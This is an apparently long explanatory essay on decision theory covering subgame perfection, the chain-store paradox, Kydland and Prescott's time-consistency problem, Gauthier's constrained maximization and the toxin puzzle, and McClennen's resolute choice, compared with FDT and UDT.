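Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, turned this equivalence into a requirement called invariance, which says that a theory of rational play should give the same answer for every tree with the same reduced normal form. They argued that Thompson's changes only present the same decision differently, which should not affect what a rational player chooses. They also proposed two further changes. De Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, proves results for all six and examines which theories of play give the same answers after them.

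Kohlberg and Mertens required both invariance and backward induction. Invariance implies that it should not matter whether a player decides everything at the start or one move at a time, which on its own could be read as endorsing policy selection. In backward induction, though, players work out the last decision in the tree first, then the one before it, and so on. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a theory that treats all the trees alike and still has each player choose sensibly at every point.

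### A threat no one would carry out

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no one can gain by changing only his own. The chain-store game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, the competitor enters and the store cooperates. In the other, he stays out because the store's strategy is to fight if he enters. He would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the store loses nothing by planning to fight, because it never has to.

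Selten thought that the second equilibrium relied on a threat no one should believe. After the competitor enters, the store gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting, so it will cooperate. The competitor knows this, so he enters. In 1965 Selten proposed a test, now called subgame perfection, that rules out the threat. A subgame is a part of the tree that is a complete game in itself, such as the store's decision after entry. The strategies must be an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) tightened the definition because some problems with unreached parts of the tree remained. Hillas and Kohlberg compare backward induction to the rule in dynamic programming that an optimal plan must be optimal from every point onward. Someone who pays Parfit's driver after reaching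 the city breaks that rule.

The verdict on the threat can depend on how one draws the tree. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, has the store choose first, out of the competitor's sight. The store's decision after entry is then no longer a separate subgame, and the threat passes sequential equilibrium, a related test for games with hidden moves. By Kohlberg and Mertens's standard, this dependence on the tree is a fault in the test. One can still reject the threat from the table alone, because cooperating is better for the store if the competitor enters and no worse if he stays out. Hillas and Kohlberg reject a threat in a game of the same shape for this reason.

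Selten also had doubts about backward induction. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), a store faces a different competitor in each of twenty towns, one after another. It will cooperate in the last town, so fighting in the nineteenth cannot deter the last competitor, and the same argument applies to every earlier town. The store therefore cooperates everywhere and earns 20 × 2 = 40. Selten did not expect well-informed people to play this way. Trockel calculates that if fighting in the first seven towns kept the next nine competitors out, the store would earn at least 9 × 5 = 45. This is a good reason to fight early, but it is an ordinary causal one, because fighting now affects what later competitors do. It would not apply if there were only one town.

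### Why the normal form does not reward a costly promise

Writing a problem in normal form, as one choice among complete strategies, does not give Parfit's hitchhiker a reason to pay. Suppose his strategies are to pay or not to pay in the city, and the driver's are to rescue him or leave him. To check for a Nash equilibrium, we hold her strategy fixed, and then paying is never better for him than not paying. He gains from a strategy of paying only if what she does depends on which strategy he has.

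Heinrich von Stackelberg had described such a dependence in 1934, in a model of two competing firms. Suppose that the price of a good is 12 minus the total number of units the firms produce, and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 units in equilibrium and earns 4 × 4 = 16. If instead one firm leads by producing 6 units, and the other sees this before responding, the follower's best response is 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18. The leader would earn more, 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, if it could secretly cut back to 4.5 units after the follower had committed to 3. Its advantage depends on being unable to do this, or at least on the follower's belief that it won't.

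The chain store would also benefit from leading. If the competitor could see its strategy before deciding, a strategy of fighting would keep him out and earn the store 5, against 2 for cooperating. As with the transparent boxes, a fairly accurate prediction is enough. Suppose the competitor guesses the store's strategy correctly with probability p, and enters only if he expects cooperation. Fighting then earns the store 5p on average, and cooperating earns 2p + 5(1 − p), so fighting is better if p is above 0.625.

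Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain power over an opponent by visibly giving up some of his own freedom. He might sign a contract with a penalty, stake his reputation, or hand the decision to an agent with strict instructions. If the chain store posted a bond of 3 that it would forfeit by cooperating, then cooperating after entry would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, and fighting would be worth 0. The competitor would then believe the threat, and the threat would pass Selten's test. But the bond works by changing the store's payoffs so that fighting is its best act after entry. Schelling's account therefore explains why a person would want to bind himself, but not what he should do if he hasn't.

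### Kydland and Prescott's inconsistent plans

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied the problem to government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They start with a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best thing to do, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. Patents raise the same issue. Once someone has invented something, society would do best to let everyone use it freely, but a government known to reason this way would discourage inventors.

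Kydland and Prescott prove the general point with two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's decisions, x₁ and x₂ the public's, and S the value of the result for society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect g₂ to be. By the second period, x₁ is in the past. A government that then picks the best g₂ considers only its direct effect on S and its effect through x₂:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0

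A government that settles the whole plan in advance also counts the effect of g₂ through x₁, so it sets a longer sum to zero:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + (∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero, which happens when the public's early decision does not respond to the later policy or when its response does not affect S. Otherwise, the government will want to abandon the best plan halfway through.

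Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the loss to society is the square of inflation plus the square of unemployment. If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 0 + 25 = 25. But once they have set wages and prices on that expectation, the government can reduce the loss to 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5 by creating 2.5 percent inflation. People foresee this. If they expect 2.5 percent, the government's best choice is 3.75 percent, and so on upward. Expectations and policy match only at 5 percent inflation, where unemployment is back at 5 percent and the loss is 50. A government that chooses the best policy at each moment therefore ends up with twice the loss it would have had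 by sticking to zero inflation.

The problem does not depend on greed or shortsightedness, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott note that it arises even if the public can predict only imperfectly. They contrast it with a game against nature, the setting in which Wald had placed statistics, since nature does not adjust to the statistician's rule as the public does to the government's. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honored both economists, called their problem the time consistency problem.

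Kydland and Prescott also simulated an investment tax credit. The simulated government estimated how firms behaved, chose the best rule for that behavior, and repeated both steps when the firms adapted. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then ended up worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

This is close to the situation of the man in front of the transparent boxes. The public forms its expectations partly by working out how policymakers decide, much as the predictor works out what he would do. The government gains from being the sort that keeps inflation low, but once people expect low inflation, it gains by inflating. Kydland and Prescott wrote that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", meaning one who does what is best at each point, and they did not conclude that a rational policymaker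 would keep to the plan unaided. They proposed taking the choice away, for instance by having Congress legislate rules for money and taxes that take effect only after two years.

Economists of the 1970s were used to ranking complete strategies at the outset, and they knew that whoever chose the best one might later want to abandon it. They treated that as a reason to bind the person to the strategy. In standard game theory and statistics, rationality did not require people to carry out a plan if they were still free to break it and would gain by doing so.

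## How close is Gauthier's constrained maximization?

David Gauthier rejected the economists' conclusion. He argued that a rational person can carry out a plan to his own disadvantage, even when nothing binds him to it, as long as he does better by being someone who carries out such plans.

Gauthier was answering a challenge from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which a "Foole" accepts that making agreements is in his interest but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would serve him better. Hobbes answered that people would refuse to deal with a known cheat, but he also relied on a sovereign to punish those who broke their word. Gauthier wanted an answer that did not need the sovereign. He proposed one in "Reason and Maximization" (1975) and developed it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive moral principles from self-interest.

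### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1. Each person gains 1/3 by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1/3 instead of the 2/3 they would have gotten if both had cooperated.

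Gauthier calls someone who takes the best act each time a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer will do his part in a joint strategy, which assigns an act to each person involved. He does so only if the strategy is roughly fair, if it would leave him better off than if everyone acted separately, and if he expects to benefit given how many others are likely to comply. He defects against people he expects to defect. Gauthier had a detailed theory of fairness, but McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the case for being a constrained maximizer does not depend on it.

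A constrained maximizer has reasons to cooperate beyond protecting his reputation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even a straightforward maximizer may cooperate for a while to keep the other player cooperating. But McClennen observes that only a constrained maximizer still cooperates on the last round, and only if he expects the other player to be one too.

*Morals by Agreement* considers two arguments about which disposition is better when everyone can see everyone else's, which Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993) describes as a competition. The argument Gauthier rejects is that straightforward maximization is better whatever others do, because it lets a person exploit those who cooperate and protects him from those who don't. Gauthier replies that this assumes others will treat him the same way whichever disposition he has. If they can see that he is a straightforward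 maximizer, they will defect and he will get a utility of 1/3. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 with other constrained maximizers and 1/3 with everyone else.

This is the same mistake as ignoring how one's policy affects whether the transparent box is full. A person's disposition affects which situations he faces, and Gauthier counts that effect in the disposition's favor. McClennen writes that the constrained maximizer gains "not in the choices he makes" but in his opportunities to choose.

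### How visible must a disposition be?

Parfit pointed out that the 1975 article assumed people could know one another's dispositions with certainty. In the book, Gauthier instead assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, q is the probability that he mistakes the other for a cooperator and the other recognizes and exploits him. Otherwise, both defect. The payoffs are 1 for exploiting the other player, c for mutual cooperation, n for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited.

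Everyone starts from n. A constrained maximizer gains c − n when he cooperates with another, which happens with probability rp. He loses n when someone exploits him, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. His expected payoff is therefore

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − n when he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq, so he expects

n + rq(1 − n)

The constrained disposition pays if the first amount is larger. Rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

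p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)]

With c = 2/3 and n = 1/3, this simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q. For instance, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, both dispositions earn 0.4, but if q falls to 0.1, constrained maximizers earn about 0.42 and straightforward maximizers about 0.37. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than eleven times q. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, p must be more than twice q.

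Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model. This happens when one constrained maximizer recognizes another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognize him and defects. Gauthier's formula leaves this case out. With the payoffs above, it slightly understates how well constrained maximizers do on average, because the pair gets 1 + 0 instead of 1/3 + 1/3.

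Franssen's other, more damaging criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. For example, when p is exactly three times q, an actor benefits from becoming a constrained maximizer only if more than half the population already are. One can also ask whether two people who each cooperate only if the other will can ever start cooperating.

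### Sincere assurances

Even if the constrained disposition benefits its holder, Gauthier still has to show that acting on it is rational. In *Morals by Agreement*, he inferred this from the rationality of the disposition. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes Gauthier's test that a disposition is rational only if no alternative would lead its holder to choices with higher expected utility. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the next step, that it is rational for someone with the cooperative disposition to cooperate with others who have it. Parfit rejected this inference, for example in his story of the robber.

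In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier asked how a person should deliberate if they want their life to go as well as possible, and no longer rested the argument on dispositions. He said the paper built on earlier ones, including "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989), but sometimes departed from them significantly.

Gauthier begins with a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together. The neighbor, who is good at detecting insincerity, will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. But once his own crops are in, the farmer will gain nothing by helping. His reputation won't matter either, because he is about to retire to Florida. If he chooses the best act each time, he knows that he won't return the help. He therefore can't sincerely say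 that he will, and each farmer harvests alone.

The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it. Gauthier accepts that the farmer could do both, but denies that he could choose both as a single plan, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to keep it. Of the plans he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and honor it. Gauthier concludes that this gives the farmer a good enough reason to help when the time comes.

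A rule that people must do everything they have sincerely said they would do would be too strict. Gauthier imagines a man who promises to meet someone the next day, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would do little harm, he should break the promise. The rule also can't be to honor only assurances that were rational to give. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something he should have known he could get for $50. If he felt free to back out of any offer he later considered too generous, sellers would have no reason to trust him.

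Gauthier's solution is to compare keeping an assurance with never having given one. If the object is worth more than $100 to the buyer, he is better off paying than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. If keeping an assurance would leave someone worse off than never having given it, he should ignore it and do whatever is now best.

### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier applied this test to a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in a man's bank account at midnight if he believes the man then intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make the man miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at judging people's intentions. By eight, the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking can't change that.

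Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational. A man who agrees with him and expects to be rational in the morning can't form the intention to drink, so he doesn't get the money. Gauthier thought that the man should form the intention and drink. A day's sickness with a million dollars is better than no sickness and no money, so he does better than if he had never formed the intention.

Gauthier imagines that the man could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight. This would be worth doing if the scholar accepted it as proof that the man intended to drink. But the man could get the same money without the night on the couch by simply making up his mind to drink. Kavka's defenders can agree that making up his mind would be best and still hold that drinking is irrational. Gauthier replies that a rational person would then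 have to outwit his own rationality. He prefers to judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on a person's life, including the options it makes available.

David Velleman objected that this kind of argument begs the question, as Verbeek explains in *Justifying Rational Choice*. Someone who chooses a way of deliberating for its good results is already deliberating in some way, and the argument has not shown that the way they are already deliberating is the right one.

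### Threats and bad luck

Someone who honors an assurance has usually received what he wanted in return, while someone who has to carry out a threat has not, because the threat failed.

In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing because he knows that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no usable lane, which is worse for him than if he had never made the threat and had maintained the lane alone. By Gauthier's test, he should therefore not carry out the threat. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it.

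This reversed Gauthier's earlier position. In a 1984 article he had defended nuclear deterrence, and Dworkin (1985) listed him among those who thought that if making a threat is rational, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Gauthier now wrote that his defense of deterrence had been mistaken if his new account was correct.

The new test also ruled out some promises that everyone would want a person to be able to make. Suppose that in the harvest story, exchanging help has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, and he finds out which only after his neighbor has helped. Promising to return the help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him, which is more than the 5 he gets from harvesting alone. The neighbor gets 10 from an exchange, 9 from harvesting alone, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. If the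 farmer promises to return the help only if he is lucky, the neighbor expects 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than 9, and refuses to help. So the farmer has to make an unconditional promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5 by promising nothing, so under Gauthier's test he should break it.

Gauthier considered returning to a view he had once defended, that the unlucky farmer should keep his promise if he still thinks it was rational given what he knew when he made it. This is close to updateless reasoning because the farmer judges his act by the probabilities he held before he learned how things would turn out, although he is bound only by a commitment he actually made. Gauthier rejected the view because the farmer now knows that the plan has made him worse off. If he keeps the promise anyway, Gauthier thought, he ignores that knowledge and acts against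 his own aim.

He softened the result by letting people adopt general policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may cost more than it gains in a particular case, but if the policy leaves the firm better off than having no policy, the firm should retaliate. The same reasoning applies to the farmer if the arrangement recurs. He gains 3 from each lucky harvest and loses 5 from each unlucky one, so two lucky harvests more than make up for an unlucky one.

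Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it. A policy cannot justify such a threat, because the loss if it failed would outweigh everything the policy had gained, however unlikely failure was. Gauthier admitted that a rational person might therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved him. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's acts will look best from every point in time.

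### Fisher's critical point

A related difficulty for Gauthier's earlier theory, raised by Parfit (2001), is that different dispositions can be good for someone at different times. Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts one of Parfit's stories. Tom always carries out his threats. He straps on a bomb and makes his neighbor Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Joe's disposition was good for him when he took the pill, but not when Tom threatened him again.

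Applying a theory based on dispositions therefore requires deciding when to assess them. Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* finds important problems in Gauthier's version and proposes a more defensible one, which assesses dispositions at what Fisher calls the critical point. In Newcomb's problem, this comes before the agent visits the predictor, when a disposition to take one box would still influence the prediction, so one-boxing is rational.

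Fisher defends this theory by asking whether it or CDT better serves the purposes for which people actually use the concept of rationality. His argument therefore relies partly on an empirical claim about how people use the concept. He does not think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer this theory to CDT.

Yudkowsky objected that the critical point could come too late. Suppose the predictor based her forecast on the state of the world before the agent was born. The agent had no dispositions then, but one who takes one box can still expect to do better. A defender of Fisher's theory replied that the critical point comes before the prediction. But the agent had no disposition to assess at that time, so one would have to look instead at whoever or whatever made him. Functional decision theory avoids this problem because the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision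 function, even if the predictor worked out that output before he was born.

### Where Gauthier and FDT disagree

Greene compares the dispute over Newcomb's problem to a disagreement about experimental design. If we keep the prediction fixed and vary only the act, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory people follow and let the predictor respond, those whose theory tells them to take one box usually get the million. Greene notes that this reasoning is still causal. Gauthier's reasoning is causal too, since he considers how a disposition or intention influences other people. FDT also counts things that depend on the agent's decision but aren't caused by it.

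The table compares Gauthier's 1994 theory with FDT, assuming that the other party's behavior depends on what the agent would decide.

| Situation | Gauthier (1994) | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker has reached the city | pay | pay |
| The $1,000,000 is in the bank and the toxin is on the table | drink | drink |
| A single exchange of help turns out badly for the farmer | don't return the help | return the help |
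| An extortionist attacks despite a policy of refusing to pay | pay, unless the policy has been worth it overall | refuse |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | refuse to pay | pay |

Gauthier's theory and FDT agree when keeping to the plan leaves the agent better off than if he had never had one, as with the hitchhiker who has his life and the toxin drinker who has his million. They disagree when the plan was a good bet that the agent has lost. Gauthier compares the actual outcome with what would have happened without the plan, while a follower of FDT still counts the outcomes that did not occur.

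In counterfactual mugging, Gauthier's theory gives the agent even less reason to pay than it gives the unlucky farmer to return the help, because the agent made no commitment before the toss. For the same reason, Gauthier's earlier view, that a person should stand by a commitment that was rational when he made it, would not require the agent to pay. Fisher's approach might favor paying, because if the critical point comes before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 more than a disposition to refuse.

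Gauthier thought it could be rational to have a policy of resisting threats, but his test limits how much a person can lose by resisting. In Soares and Fallenstein's extortion case, refusing after the virus is out costs the system $50 million more than paying. By Gauthier's test, refusing is rational only if the policy has saved the system at least that much on other occasions, or can be expected to. In Joe's case, no benefit from the policy on other occasions could make up for his death, so by the same test he should shine Tom's shoes. A follower of FDT would refuse in both cases if he expected his policy to prevent enough threats, even though refusing would sometimes be disastrous for him.

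In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against an exact copy of himself. Two constrained maximizers who know that they are copies will cooperate, and so will two followers of FDT. But suppose the twins are in sealed rooms and can't observe anything about each other. An agent who chooses his disposition for its effects on others now has no reason to become a constrained maximizer, because his twin can't respond to it. A follower of FDT still has a reason to cooperate, because the same function determines what both twins do.

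The two theories also differ on how to treat someone who cooperates unconditionally. A constrained maximizer, as *Morals by Agreement* defines him, cooperates with her because he expects her to cooperate. A follower of FDT defects because she would cooperate whatever he decided.

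## How does McClennen's resolute choice compare?

Gauthier's farmer gains by being someone who keeps his word, because his neighbor responds to that trait. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a person could also gain by keeping to a plan when nobody else is involved. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he called this resolute choice and contrasted it with two older ways of dealing with a foreseeable change of mind.

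### Three ways to handle a change of mind

The economist Robert Strotz raised the problem in 1956. A consumer plans his future spending to get the most utility as he sees it now. Later he departs from the plan, even though his income and desires turned out exactly as he expected. In *Connections*, a chapter of his book, McClennen notes that Strotz's technical work mostly concerned people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Such a person might want to save next year's bonus but want to spend it when it arrives.

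In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito illustrates the possible responses with Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The man would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Failing that, he would rather never take it than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to keep taking it.

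A naive chooser starts taking the drug, planning to stop later, but becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he would not stop, so he rules out that plan and never starts. Strotz called this consistent planning. A resolute chooser takes the drug for a while and then stops as planned, even though by then he would rather continue.

An addict may be unable to choose resolutely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice does not suit Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would transform his preferences. McClennen was mainly concerned with people whose tastes stay the same but who rank their options differently once they learn more. He wrote in *Connections* that resolute choice solves "a very specific problem", which is how to stay dynamically consistent when one's preferences do not fit expected utility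 theory.

### Four principles and the independence axiom

Many people have such preferences in Allais's example of the hundred tickets, in the version where tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Before the draw, they would choose the risky option, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, over the safe one, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. But they would choose the safe option if they knew that their ticket was among the first 34.

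One simple rule that produces this pattern is to value an option at its average payout, minus $50 if the outcome is uncertain. After a lucky draw, the safe option is worth $2,400 and the risky one 33/34 × $2,500 − $50, or about $2,376. Before the draw, the safe option is worth 0.34 × $2,400 − $50 = $766 and the risky one 0.33 × $2,500 − $50 = $775.

This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a chance p of A to the same chance of B, provided that both gambles otherwise give the same outcome, Q. Here p is 0.34 and Q is winning nothing.

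McClennen broke the case for the axiom down into principles about choice over time:

- *Simple reduction.* When a person makes a single choice at the start and leaves the rest to chance, he ranks plans only by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes.
- *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.* He ranks plans the same way whether he will carry them out step by step or can set up a mechanism at the start to do it for him. Together with simple reduction, this gives what McClennen calls plan reduction, on which the value of any plan depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities.
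- *Separability.* At any later point, he chooses as he would if the remaining options were a completely new problem.
- *Dynamic consistency.* What he chooses later agrees with the plan that he judged best at the start.

Suppose he prefers A to B. Separability implies that he will choose A if chance gives him the opportunity. Dynamic consistency then requires the plan he judges best at the start to include choosing A. The coincidence principle implies that he would pick the same plan if a mechanism were going to carry it out. Simple reduction therefore implies that he prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, as the independence axiom requires. Anyone with Allais's preferences must give up at least one of the four principles.

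Raiffa made the independence axiom seem natural with a 1968 example, which Lotito describes. A person draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what the prize for orange would have been, and whether the choice the person announces before the draw should differ from the one they make after it. Someone who answers no to both questions has accepted the independence axiom. A resolute chooser with Allais's preferences makes the same choice before and after the draw, but lets it depend on the orange prize.

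### A ticket holder's choices

McClennen tested the three types of chooser on a problem with an extra option. Before the draw, the person can exchange his ticket for one that pays $2,401 if it is among the first 34 and $1 otherwise. If he keeps his original ticket, he decides between the safe and risky options after hearing whether it is among the first 34. Under the $50 rule, the exchange is worth 0.34 × $2,401 + 0.66 × $1 − $50 = $767 before the draw.

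The naive chooser keeps his ticket because he plans to take the risky option, which is worth $775. If his ticket is among the first 34, he compares $2,376 with $2,400 and takes the safe option. He has in effect followed the plan worth $766. If he had exchanged his ticket, he would have a dollar more, whatever number he drew.

The sophisticated chooser knows that he would switch to the safe option, so he rules out the risky plan. That leaves $766 for keeping the ticket and $767 for exchanging it, so he exchanges it. The resolute chooser keeps his ticket and, if it is among the first 34, takes the risky option as planned.

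| Chooser | What he does | Value before the draw | Principle he gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps the ticket, then takes the safe option | $766 | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | exchanges the ticket | $767 | normal-form/extensive-form coincidence |
| Resolute | keeps the ticket, then takes the risky option | $775 | separability |

The sophisticated chooser gives up coincidence because he would select the risky plan if a mechanism could carry it out for him. He would even pay almost $8 for the mechanism. He may also avoid free information. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses a case from Rachael Briggs in which a sophisticated chooser turns down information that comes with a small bonus, because he knows it would lead him to choices he now wants to avoid. Briggs objects that he could have taken the bonus and still made the choices he wanted. Buchak, who defends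 preferences that violate the independence axiom, replies that this option is not really available to someone who can't decide now what he will do later.

McClennen drops separability for a practical reason. Hammond had argued that people who violate the independence axiom can end up with plans that are worse by their own standards. This happens to the naive and sophisticated ticket holders, but not to the resolute one, who shares their preferences before the draw and gets the plan he most wants. However, if he draws a lucky ticket, he turns down a certain $2,400 for a gamble that he would refuse if someone offered him the same choice without the earlier draw.

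### Machina's route to the same behavior

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina defended the same behavior without relying on a resolve. He rejected what he called consequentialism, the assumption that a person partway through a decision tree should choose as though the rest of the tree had never existed. Machina's agent keeps applying his original ranking to the whole gamble, including the parts that did not happen. Lotito explains that the agent regards a risk he has run as something he has "consumed", not as something irrelevant.

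After hearing that his ticket is among the first 34, Machina's agent therefore still counts the 66 tickets he did not draw when he evaluates his options. He compares $775 with $766, rather than $2,376 with $2,400, and takes the risky option without feeling he has given anything up.

Lotito considers McClennen's and Machina's theories substantially equivalent, and Machina listed resolute choice among the antecedents of his own. Formally, McClennen takes the plan judged best at the start and requires later choices to match it, while Machina extends the agent's original preferences to cover later choices as well. Machina's agent can therefore work out what to do from the original gamble even if he never formed a plan. This makes him more like an updateless agent, who also takes into account possibilities he has since ruled out. But Machina used the idea to defend preferences that violate expected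 utility theory, not to deal with predictors.

### What resolute choice shares with UDT

McClennen and Dai both reject separability, but for nearly opposite reasons. McClennen wanted to protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. If the ticket holder maximized his average payout, he would not need resolve, because he would prefer the risky option both before the draw ($825 to $816) and after it (about $2,426 to $2,400). Dai's agent does maximize expected utility, and it departs from separability because what it gets can depend on what it would do in situations other than the one it is in.

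In comments on LessWrong, Sylvester Kollin argues that resolute choice is much more permissive than UDT. As Kollin reads McClennen, a resolute chooser only has to rank plans as he would if each were a single choice, and to keep ranking the same plan highest throughout. He doesn't have to maximize expected utility relative to his prior. Suppose the chooser hears about Omega's coin before the toss and cares only about the worst that can happen. He will resolve to refuse, since paying could cost him $100 and refusing costs him nothing. He is still resolute, but a follower of UDT who values every dollar equally would pay.

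Kollin also points out that a sophisticated chooser refuses to pay Omega and is still dynamically consistent. The chooser knew he wouldn't pay, so he never planned to and has no plan to abandon. Defenders of UDT therefore need more than the complaint that other agents fail to carry out their plans.

Resolute choice, on the usual reading, also differs from UDT in requiring the agent to have adopted a plan earlier. The agent in counterfactual mugging has no such plan, because he first hears of the game after the coin toss. A follower of UDT pays anyway, because he follows the policy that would have looked best before the toss, whether or not he thought about it then.

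McClennen did consider the hypothetical version. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, cites a note in his 1990 book about someone who never resolved to do anything. According to Piper, McClennen accepted that such a person could still treat as relevant what he would have resolved if he had considered the matter earlier. A follower of UDT asks something very close to this, and McClennen published the note nineteen years before Dai's post. But he did not want to detach resolute choice from its practical benefits. Piper argues that it can be detached, and that it then becomes what Kant would have called a law of rationality instead of a useful rule.

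McClennen's principles take the outcomes of each plan and their probabilities as given. They include no method for working out those probabilities when a predictor or a copy of the agent is involved. Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine and the graphs in FDT are meant to provide one. McClennen did apply resolute choice to the prisoner's dilemma in his 1988 essay, arguing that rational people who know each other to be rational should cooperate because each advances his own interests by doing so. Unlike FDT's argument for cooperating with a copy, his argument depends on what the players know about each other.

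McClennen's framework is broader in that it covers agents whose desires change over time, such as Strotz's consumer. Dai's algorithm comes with a single utility function, so it doesn't apply to this consumer unless someone first decides which of the consumer's desires the function should represent.

### Does a resolute chooser act against his preferences?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether resolute choice makes sense. If an agent's preferences reflect everything he cares about, it is hard to see what it would mean for him to choose against them for the sake of a plan. If he values keeping his commitments, a description of the outcomes should include whether he kept them, and keeping to the plan may simply be what he prefers. Defenders of resolute choice may instead be thinking of later "choices" that the agent is not free to make. In that case he has bound himself,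 which leaves open what a free agent should do.

McClennen had already denied that a resolute chooser acts against his preferences. He wrote in the 1988 essay that a rational agent always does what he most prefers at the time. Having adopted the plan, the ticket holder prefers the risky option, although he would prefer the safe one if he considered the two outcomes in isolation. McClennen knew that preferences that shift with context are often irrational, as when people change their minds because the same options are worded differently. But he thought such preferences are useful in some situations, and that this makes them rational.

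This answers the charge of incoherence but raises two problems. If the ticket holder's preferences really change when he adopts the plan, a sophisticated chooser who could rely on the same change would also keep his ticket, and the two choosers would no longer differ. It also isn't clear that someone can acquire a preference because having it would be useful. Kavka raised much the same doubt about the man who wants to intend to drink the toxin.

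Readers disagree about what McClennen meant by resolute choice. Kollin finds his presentation unclear in places, because resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to where one is in a decision tree, and someone could have one without the other. Piper reads McClennen's commitment as a disposition to follow a rule, but agrees with him that resolute choice is an exercise of reason, not willpower. Buchak allows a resolute chooser to follow either his earliest preferences or a compromise among the preferences he has at different times. She thinks resolute choice fits best with the view that the agent is a person who lasts through time, not a series of momentary selves. Kollin's impression is that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or meaningless, at least as a rule based on preference.

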